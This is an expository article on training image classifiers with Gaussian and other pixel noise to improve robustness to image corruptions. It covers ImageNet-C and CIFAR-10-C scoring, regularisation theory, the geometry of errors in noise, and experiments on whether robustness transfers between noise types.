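# Training image classifiers on Gaussian and adversarially learned noise to resist image corruptions

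## Image noise, corruption benchmarks and the basic training procedure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through long chains of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program tunes on labelled pictures until the outputs mostly match the labels. In noise training, the program also randomly alters a picture's pixels before the picture enters the network. The aim is to make the trained classifier more accurate on pictures that are grainy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed.

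Developers usually report clean accuracy, the share of uncorrupted test images that a classifier labels correctly. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so patterns in one set tend to hold in the other, including patterns that image corruption easily destroys. A network that recognises a dog by the fine texture of its coat can therefore have high clean accuracy and still fail on a photograph taken in the dark. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in this research, correctly labels 76.1% of the clean test images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On corrupted copies of those images, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured an accuracy of 39.2% in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*.

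The formal version of the distinction comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let $f$ be the classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that supplies pictures $x$ with their labels $y$, and $C$ a collection of common corruptions $c$, meaning non-malicious degradations that leave the correct label unchanged. Clean accuracy is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x)=y]$. Corruption robustness averages the same quantity over the corruptions:

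$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(c(x))=y]\big]$$

Much of the literature on "robustness" concerns worst-case accuracy under small disturbances $\delta$ that an attacker fits to the classifier, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\mathbb{P}[f(x+\delta)=y]$. Fog and sensor grain do not depend on the classifier, so average accuracy is the natural measure for them.

### Five kinds of pixel noise

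A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, scaled here so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. From now on, $x$ is one such number. The function clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and $z$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The table applies each kind of noise, with one example draw, to a dark value, 0.2, and a bright one, 0.8.

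| Noise | Formula for the noisy value | Example draw | 0.2 becomes | 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.18 | $\text{clip}(x+\sigma z)$ | $z=1$ | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Uniform, a = 0.31 | $\text{clip}(x+u)$, $u$ uniform on $[-a,a]$ | $u=0.18$ | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Speckle, σ = 0.18 | $\text{clip}(x(1+\sigma z))$ | $z=1$ | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Shot (Poisson), λ = 12 | $\text{clip}(k/\lambda)$, $k\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda x)$ | $k=4$ for the dark value, $k=13$ for the bright | 0.33 | 1 (clipped from 1.08) |
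| Impulse (salt-and-pepper), p = 0.09 | 0 with probability $p/2$, 1 with probability $p/2$, otherwise $x$ | the draw lands on white | 1 | 1 |

The formulas for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise follow Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, who list the standard benchmark's noise settings. The speckle formula follows Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.perturbation*, a software library's adaptation of the benchmark code. Uniform noise has no agreed form. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) adds scaled uniform noise to the image and clips the result, much as in the table. Cohen and Gilmore instead blend the image with uniform noise, which also lowers the image's contrast.

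Gaussian and uniform noise move the dark and the bright value by the same 0.18. Speckle moves them in proportion to their brightness, by 0.036 and 0.144. Shot noise also grows with brightness, but less than proportionally. Its parameter λ can be read as the average number of photons that a fully bright pixel collects, so the dark pixel collects 2.4 on average and the bright one 9.6. The standard deviation of the resulting value, $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$, is 0.13 for the dark pixel and 0.26 for the bright one. A pixel at exactly 0 stays black under both speckle and shot noise. Impulse noise replaces the value instead of shifting it. Either pixel has a 91% chance of staying unchanged, but if it is replaced, only the neighbouring pixels give any indication of its original value.

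Clipping makes these types of noise more alike at high noise levels. At σ = 0.18, Gaussian noise pushes the dark value below 0 in about 13% of draws. At σ = 0.5, roughly 40% of draws push it outside the valid range, and clipping sets it to pure black or full brightness, so strong Gaussian noise has some of the same effect as impulse noise.

All five have rough physical counterparts. Gaussian noise resembles what a camera produces in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors cause impulse noise. The multiplicative formula is a simple approximation of real speckle, which is an interference pattern in radar and ultrasound images. Every formula above draws the noise for each value independently. Blur, fog and snow change whole neighbourhoods of pixels together, so it is far from obvious that training on independent noise should help with them.

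Strength settings are not comparable across noise types. On MNIST-C, a corrupted set of handwritten digits, an ordinary small network tested by Cohen and Gilmore scored 98.9% on clean images, 85.0% under shot noise and 41.7% under impulse noise. Part of the gap between the two noises arises because the impulse noise changes the average pixel twice as much, and part probably because shot noise leaves the digits' black background unchanged.

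### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation pictures, which play no part in training. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

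Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every picture. For Gaussian noise the severities are σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. On the usual scale of 256 brightness steps, the weakest typically shifts a value by about 20 steps and the strongest by almost 100. Shot noise runs from λ = 60 down to λ = 3, where a lower λ means fewer photons and more noise. Impulse noise replaces between 3% and 27% of the values. Hendrycks and Dietterich store the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the Gaussian noise images also contain slight compression artifacts.

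*SwordBench* (2026), a study of image representations, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object altogether. Pixel noise is still a problem for models like CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the web. In the study's plots, CLIP's accuracy falls visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich added four held-out corruptions, one per group, so that researchers can tune a method without using the test corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. They also made CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same design to the test set of CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. Its noise is much milder. The Gaussian levels run from σ = 0.04 to 0.10, so the strongest falls between the first and second severities of ImageNet-C.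 Training noise of σ = 0.3 is therefore within the range tested by ImageNet-C but three times the maximum in CIFAR-10-C. This difference matters when comparing studies that seem to disagree about how much noise is good.

### Scores that can disagree

Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted test images that a model labels correctly, averaged over severities and corruption types. Non-noise accuracy is the same average without the noise group, that is, over the 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C. Many papers report a third figure, the mean corruption error or mCE, for which lower is better. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network that serves only as a yardstick, and then average:

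$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

The division accounts for some corruptions being harder than others. It also changes how much weight each one gets. Suppose a benchmark had only two corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's error rates on them as 88.6% and 56.5%. Models A and B are invented.

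| Model | Error on Gaussian noise | Error on brightness | Corruption accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 56.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| A | 50% | 40% | 55% | 63.6% |
| B | 62% | 30% | 54% | 61.5% |

Model A has higher accuracy, but model B has a lower mCE. One point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much in the mCE as one point on Gaussian noise because AlexNet made fewer mistakes on brightness. On the real benchmark, AlexNet's three highest error rates are all in the noise group, so reducing error by one point on a noise corruption lowers the mCE less than the same reduction on any other corruption. A method that mostly improves results on the noise group will therefore look somewhat better in corruption accuracy than in mCE.

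Neither score separates robustness from general accuracy. The mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error, to measure only the error added by corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Comparisons between architectures need this correction, but comparisons of one architecture with and without noise training mostly do not, provided that clean accuracy does not change.

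### The training loop

In ordinary training, the program repeatedly takes a batch of labelled pictures, runs them through the network, computes a loss that measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

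Gaussian noise training changes only the input. For a picture $x$, now with all its pixel values together, the program draws an independent Gaussian value for every entry, adds the resulting array $\delta$ to the picture, clips the sum to the valid range and computes the same loss against the same label. Rusak and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

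where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy. The inner average means that the program draws fresh noise every time a picture comes round, so the network cannot simply memorise one noisy copy. Nothing in the objective asks for the noise to be removed. The network only has to give the right label in spite of it.

In practice, many experimenters add noise to only a fraction $q$ of the images in each batch. The loss is then $(1-q)$ times the clean loss plus $q$ times the noisy loss. Rusak and colleagues set $q$ to one half to protect clean accuracy.

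One alternative to keeping the usual loss is stability training, which penalises the network when its output on a noisy picture differs from its output on the clean original. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 this way for five epochs (passes through the training data) with uniform noise. The mCE was worse than without stability training at every noise strength they tried, and performance did not improve even on the benchmark's noise corruptions. This early result was rather discouraging, but five epochs of one variant are limited evidence about noise training in general.

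The studies differ in four other ways. The noise can come from a fixed formula or from a small network that learns which noise harms the classifier most. The noise level σ can be fixed or drawn anew for each image. The share of noisy images in a batch can be anything up to the whole batch. Training can start from random weights or, in fine-tuning, from a network already trained on clean images.

Studies rarely vary these choices one at a time. Ford and colleagues (2019) trained an InceptionV3 network from scratch, added noise to every image with σ drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum, and found only a small benefit on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with half of each batch clean, got their best results from a single fixed σ, and found a much larger benefit. The two set-ups differ in at least four respects, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone which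 of them caused the difference in benefit.

### When the test contains the training noise

ImageNet-C is meant to estimate how a classifier handles corruptions that its developers did not foresee. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. Training on Gaussian noise is a problem because Gaussian noise is one of those corruptions. Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, so a network that gained 30 points of accuracy on each of those three and nothing on the other 12 would raise its average corruption accuracy by 6 points, which would look like a respectable improvement in overall robustness.

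Leaving out only Gaussian noise would not be enough, because similar kinds of noise would stay in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rules explicitly permit training on uniform noise, for example, yet uniform and Gaussian noise have practically the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues found that the median size of the noise needed to make that network mislabel a picture was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise (a σ of about 0.1 for a standard 224-by-224 colour picture).

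In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how similar training distortions and test corruptions look to a neural network. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, greater similarity was clearly associated with lower error. Two distortions can be similar without sharing a formula. For example, training on overlaid, shifted copies of a picture helps against motion blur because the result looks like motion blur. Similar images can also help when they are a small part of the training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and kept reducing the share of impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. Keeping the share of noisy training images small therefore doesn't rule out that a classifier has, in effect, trained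 on the test corruptions.

The sensible remedy is to report non-noise accuracy next to the full score. Rusak and colleagues do this, and they put a score in brackets whenever the test set contains a corruption used in training. They also trained a separate model on speckle, the held-out noise, which technically follows the benchmark's rules. But speckle grows with brightness much as shot noise does, so that model's score on the noise group also overstates its robustness. Non-noise accuracy does not measure whether a network trained on one type of noise is robust to another, so this requires separate tests.

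For the largest current models, the overlap extends well beyond noise. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of pictures scraped from the web, and easily found examples resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C. Models trained on such collections now score close together near the top of a simplified 16-class version of the benchmark, and their scores no longer show whether they generalise or were just trained on similar corruptions. Older networks trained on ImageNet alone are less accurate, but they are better for studying this question because the experimenter knows much better which degradations the training included.

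## What theory predicts about training with noise

Two lines of theory apply to training with noise. One uses calculus to derive how weak noise changes the function a network learns. The other uses geometry to relate a classifier's error rate in noise to the distance between an image and the nearest misclassified image. Both give simple formulas for linear classifiers. Deep networks only partly meet the assumptions, so the limits of each result matter.

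### Weak noise as a penalty on the gradient

Suppose that a network has a single numerical output $f(x)$ and that training minimises the squared error $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$ against a target $y$. The program adds to each of the $n$ pixel values an independent noise value $\delta_i$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expands the output in powers of the noise:

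$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i\delta_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\delta_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The next step is to insert this into the squared error and average over the noise. A single $\delta_i$ averages to zero, as does the product of two different ones, while $\delta_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. Up to order $\sigma^2$, the average loss is

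$$\tfrac12(f-y)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}(f-y)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the pixels. The third can be negative, but Bishop shows that it is negligible at the solution. (His printed formula has an extra factor of one half in this term, which doesn't affect the result.) With plenty of data, a sufficiently flexible network minimises squared error by outputting the average target for each input, and weak noise shifts that solution only by order $\sigma^2$. The average of $f-y$ is then also of order $\sigma^2$, even if individual errors are large, so the third term is of order $\sigma^4$. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reaches the same result for a network that fits every training point almost exactly, so that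 $f-y$ is close to zero at those points.

This leaves the clean loss plus $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2$. The added term is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way of favouring smooth functions by penalising their derivatives. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is $w$ and all second derivatives are zero, so the result is exact at any noise level. Noise training then amounts to the usual penalty on large weights.

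Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead. For any smooth loss, the leading effect of weak noise is proportional to the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, as *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) explains. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the penalty for modern classifiers. With two classes it simplifies to

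$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to one class and $a$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two classes are equally likely and only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Weak noise should therefore flatten the output mainly around ambiguous pictures and have little effect on those that the network already classifies with confidence.

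*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) derives the same leading term for a form of stability training that compares output probabilities. In a test of the prediction, a ResNet-18 trained with the paper's method had smaller loss gradients and lower curvature around CIFAR-10 validation images than an ordinary ResNet-18.

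### Where the approximation stops being valid

Bishop's result relies on a Taylor expansion, which requires weak noise. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) connects Gaussian noise training with the heat kernel, the formula for how heat spreads. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the loss across neighbouring images much as heat flow evens out temperatures, and this holds at every noise level. The paper also shows that the expansion's accuracy depends on how smooth the network is overall, so some networks need weaker noise than others.

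The gradient penalty approximates the loss under noise well only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the model's slope changes noticeably. As an invented example, suppose a one-input model $f(x)=\sin(kx)$ fits its clean targets perfectly. Averaged over all $x$, the gradient penalty is $k^2\sigma^2/4$, while the exact loss under noise is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2})$. At $k\sigma=0.3$ the two are almost equal, at 0.0225 and 0.0220. At $k\sigma=2$ the penalty is 1.00, but the exact loss is only 0.43. The penalty keeps growing as $k\sigma$ increases, even though the exact loss never exceeds 0.5.

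Clipping also means that a black pixel can only become brighter, so its noise averages about $0.4\sigma$ instead of zero. The first-order terms then don't cancel, and the gradient penalty is no longer the leading effect for images with large black or white areas.

The approximation holds up well in small networks. Camuto and colleagues added noise to the input and every hidden layer of six-layer networks on CIFAR-10. For noise variances from 0.1 to 4, the explicit penalty at the start of training was larger than everything the approximation leaves out. When they trained small networks on photographs of house numbers with the penalty instead of the noise, the test loss followed nearly the same course as it did with the noise. These experiments did not measure accuracy on corrupted images.

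### The distance to the nearest error

The geometric theory starts from the set of pictures that a classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier with two classes, this set is a half-space: everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the straight-line distance from a clean picture to that boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate in noise is therefore $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives the formula that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use:

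$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

In one example, a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the image. The typical noisy copy is at distance $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so this distance is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. With only three values, it would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. In high dimensions, a classifier can therefore be right on 99% of large random changes and still fail on a much smaller change in the wrong direction. This explains why adversarial examples, which are made with small changes chosen to cause a mistake, lie so close to ordinary images.

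The formula also predicts that noise training will give some protection against such changes, because a lower error rate in noise means a more distant boundary, but the distance grows slowly. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.31, and an error rate of one in a million moves it only to 0.48. Real networks have much higher error rates. Ford and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

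Deep networks have curved decision boundaries. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary is flat enough, the length of random noise needed to change a label is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, their proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 15,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. Networks may follow the rule without meeting this strict condition, so experiments have to determine how well the rule applies.

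Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that produces a 1% error rate with the distance to the closest error that a gradient-based search could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images were close to the linear prediction, for both ordinary and noise-trained networks. However, the search can miss closer errors. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024.

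A classifier for handwritten digits did not follow this pattern. Training against small worst-case changes made it robust to them, but it was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the model's departure from linearity. Earlier researchers had found that it thresholds its inputs, turning grey values nearly black or white.

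### What the isoperimetric inequality adds

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a result that needs no assumption about the classifier. Take all noisy copies of one picture at noise level σ, and let $E$ be any error set that contains a share $\mu<\tfrac12$ of them. For every distance $\epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{distance to }E\le\epsilon\big]\ge\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

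Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The median reaches this limit when the errors fill a half-space, so a flat boundary gives the largest median distance for a given error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues found that the five networks they examined were already close to this limit, so making noisy pictures much safer from small changes would require a lower error rate in noise.

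The inequality limits how far noisy images typically are from an error, but it does not limit that distance for the clean image. Suppose a classifier is correct for every image within distance 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere else. At σ = 0.1 it makes about 1% errors in noise, and half of the noisy copies are within roughly 0.16 of an error, as the inequality requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, while the half-space formula predicts 0.23. The distance can also be smaller than the formula predicts, because a tiny region of errors right next to the clean image would hardly affect the error rate in noise. For clean images, the formula is therefore an empirical regularity that networks can deviate from in either direction.

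The same expression gives a real guarantee for a different kind of classifier. In randomised smoothing, a program classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies receives the correct label, the vote stays correct for every change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With 99% of the copies correct at σ = 0.1, this limit is again 0.23. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, they guaranteed the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. The guarantee does not cover a noise-trained network that classifies each picture once, without added noise.

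### An average over a sphere, a maximum inside a ball

The squared length of the noise is a sum of $n$ independent terms that each average $\sigma^2$. With thousands of terms, the sum varies little relative to its mean. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, almost all noise vectors have lengths between 5.3 and 5.8 before clipping. Noisy copies therefore lie very close to a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt n$ around the clean picture, and practically none lie well inside it.

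Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, use this to compare noise training with worst-case adversarial training, which computes for each image the small change that raises the loss most. The two methods minimise, approximately,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|=\sigma\sqrt n}\big[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)$$

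If the maximum loss over the ball is low, the loss is low at every point inside it, including the clean image. A low average loss over the sphere still allows rare high losses there and does not limit the loss inside. The ball was also much smaller than the sphere in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The best radius for adversarial training was 0.1, while the best Gaussian noise had a typical length of 2.77 when added to every image (σ = 0.05) and 5.54 when added to half of them (σ = 0.1).

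The gap in the noise objective would be harmless for a linear classifier. Its cross-entropy loss is convex, meaning it curves upwards or stays straight along every line, so the loss at the centre can't exceed the average over the sphere. Kireev and colleagues measured σ-overfitting in deep networks, with the lowest loss near the training noise level and higher loss at weaker noise. A linear classifier could not behave that way, so the half-space model must fail for these networks somewhere between the clean image and the sphere.

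### How the predictions compare with measured accuracy

If weak noise works only by penalising the gradient, a direct gradient penalty should give the same benefit. Kireev and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10-C, tuning the strength of each method separately. The noise and non-noise averages in the table are calculated from their results for the individual corruptions.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | Noise group | Non-noise accuracy | Defocus blur | Fog |
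|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 52.9% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 88.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 78.3% | 69.6% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 71.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 86.5% | 78.7% |

The gradient penalty raised corruption accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 10.4 for the better form of noise training. On the noise group, its gain was roughly half that of noise training. These results support Kireev and colleagues' conclusion that gradient regularisation cannot explain the benefit of noise training, but their penalty follows an older method that acts on the gradient of the loss, not of the output. With two classes, this replaces the factor $p(1-p)$ by $(1-p)^2$, which is about a hundred times smaller at $p=0.99$. The experiment therefore tested a penalty closely related, but not identical,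 to the one the theory predicts.

Varying the share of noisy images tests the theory more sharply. If a fraction $q$ of the images receives noise, the small-noise theory gives the clean loss plus $q\sigma^2/2$ times the same penalty, so only the product $q\sigma^2$ matters. Noise of σ = 0.1 on half the images should then have the same effect as σ = 0.07 on all of them. Kireev and colleagues tried both shares with the same five noise levels, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.2 and included 0.05 and 0.08. The best results for half and for all of the images still differed by 4.5 points. The second-order approximation is evidently too crude at the noise levels that work best in practice.

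Neither theory makes a prediction for blur or fog. Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so the formulas contain only the length of a disturbance, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Kireev and colleagues found that fog and brightness changes move a CIFAR-10 image by similar distances, about 7 on average. After training with noise on every image, accuracy was 71.5% on fog and 91.0% on brightness.

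The training noise contains nothing like fog. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1 along any fixed direction, while the mildest fog in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by 2.8 on average, or 28 standard deviations. Any effect on performance under fog must therefore come from how the network generalises beyond its noisy training images. In the table, both forms of noise training reduce performance on fog, while their effect on defocus blur is positive or negative depending on the share of noisy images.

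## Experiments that train on one noise and test on another

In the first experiments, training on one kind of noise had much narrower benefits than the weak-noise theory implies. In that theory, uniform and Gaussian noise of equal variance lead to the same gradient penalty, so a network trained on one kind of additive noise should handle any other kind of the same strength.

### Fine-tuning on noise or blur

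Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, adapted VGG16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet, to four smaller collections of photographs. They first fine-tuned it on clean images, then trained one copy on images with Gaussian noise and another on images with Gaussian blur. They left half of each batch clean and distorted the other half with a random strength, up to σ = 0.39 for noise and a width of 10 pixels for blur. They also trained a single network on both distortions. Handling both is demanding because noise adds fine detail to a picture and blur removes it.

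The table shows results for two of the collections, Caltech101 and Caltech256, which contain photographs of common objects. Each score is the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion strength, which is roughly the average accuracy over the levels tested.

| Fine-tuned on | Caltech101, noise | Caltech101, blur | Caltech256, noise | Caltech256, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
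| Noise | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Noise and blur | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Training on either noise or blur helped little with the other distortion, but it did little harm. Dodge and Karam conclude that a network can adapt to one distortion but not to several at once. The Caltech101 scores support only the first part of this conclusion, because the network trained on both distortions did nearly as well on each as the network trained on that distortion alone. On Caltech256 it fell further behind, especially on blur.

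Their own remedy was to keep the clean, noise and blur networks and add a small fourth network that weights the three outputs according to the picture. On Caltech101, this combination scored 0.80 on noise and 0.72 on blur, slightly above the single network trained on both, but it needs three full copies of VGG16.

Dodge and Karam also looked for a cause inside the networks. They adjusted random images step by step to activate individual units in a late layer as strongly as possible. For some units in the fine-tuned networks, the search could not start, which suggests that fine-tuning had switched those units off. If a network copes with noise by discarding some of its features, there is no particular reason to expect it to do better on blur.

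This failure is not very surprising, because blur and noise are so different. It is harder to explain why training on one kind of pixel noise would fail to help with another. In an appendix to *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) mention that fine-tuning on uniform noise did not improve accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. They called the experiments preliminary and gave no figures.

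### Specialists, pairs and all-but-one networks

The full experiment appeared a year later. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. This left about a fifth of the original training images, and guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. They prepared nine versions of the images:

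- ordinary colour
- greyscale
- reduced contrast
- low-pass filtering, which blurs the picture
- high-pass filtering, which keeps mainly edges and fine detail
- phase noise, which randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up the picture
- rotation
- salt-and-pepper noise
- uniform noise

All the networks were ResNet-50s that started from random weights. Nine specialists each trained on one version for 100 epochs. Each network in another set trained for 200 epochs on equal parts uniform noise and one other version. Two all-but-one networks trained for 200 epochs on eight versions, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. For each training image, the program picked one version at random and then one strength from the levels used in the tests.

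Geirhos and colleagues compared the networks with people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. Networks trained on a single distortion beat these observers by a large margin on that distortion. They had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, only an informal impression that it is about as hard as uniform noise. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. On other distortions, training on a single distortion sometimes gave slightly higher accuracy than training on ordinary colour images, and sometimes lower.

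The comparison with people depends heavily on the set-up. In Dodge and Karam (2017), *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, networks fine-tuned on noise improved but stayed well below human accuracy at telling ten dog breeds apart in noisy pictures. However, the networks had only 25 training images per breed, and people could look at example photographs while deciding. The human results therefore leave open whether noise training is enough to match human vision. The networks' near-chance scores on unfamiliar noise do not depend on the comparison with people.

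Training on a second distortion as well did not clearly solve the problem. Networks trained on two distortions outperformed those trained on one, both on the distortions they had trained on and on a few others, but they had also trained for twice as long. A network trained only on uniform noise also improved when trained for that long, so Geirhos and colleagues suspect that training time explains much of the gain.

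Each network trained on all but one noise reached high accuracy on the eight image versions it was trained on, so a single ResNet-50 had enough capacity to handle them. Accuracy on the left-out noise was only about 11 to 14%. Networks specialised for those noises scored above 70%, so the images still contained enough information to recognise the objects.

### How strong the noise was

Rusak and colleagues, who found that moderate Gaussian noise helps on many ImageNet-C corruptions, object that this experiment used "vastly higher noise severities" than theirs. The noise's strength is easy to underestimate from the published settings because Geirhos and colleagues converted each picture to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30% before adding either noise. This compresses all pixel values to between 0.35 and 0.65. For uniform noise, they then added a random value between $-w$ and $w$ to each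 pixel.

Uniform noise of width $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt3$. Dividing this by 0.3 gives the σ of noise that would be equally strong relative to a full-contrast picture. The table lists this σ for each noise level, ignoring clipping, which affects only the two widest levels.

| Width $w$ | Standard deviation | Equivalent σ at full contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
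| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 1.73 |

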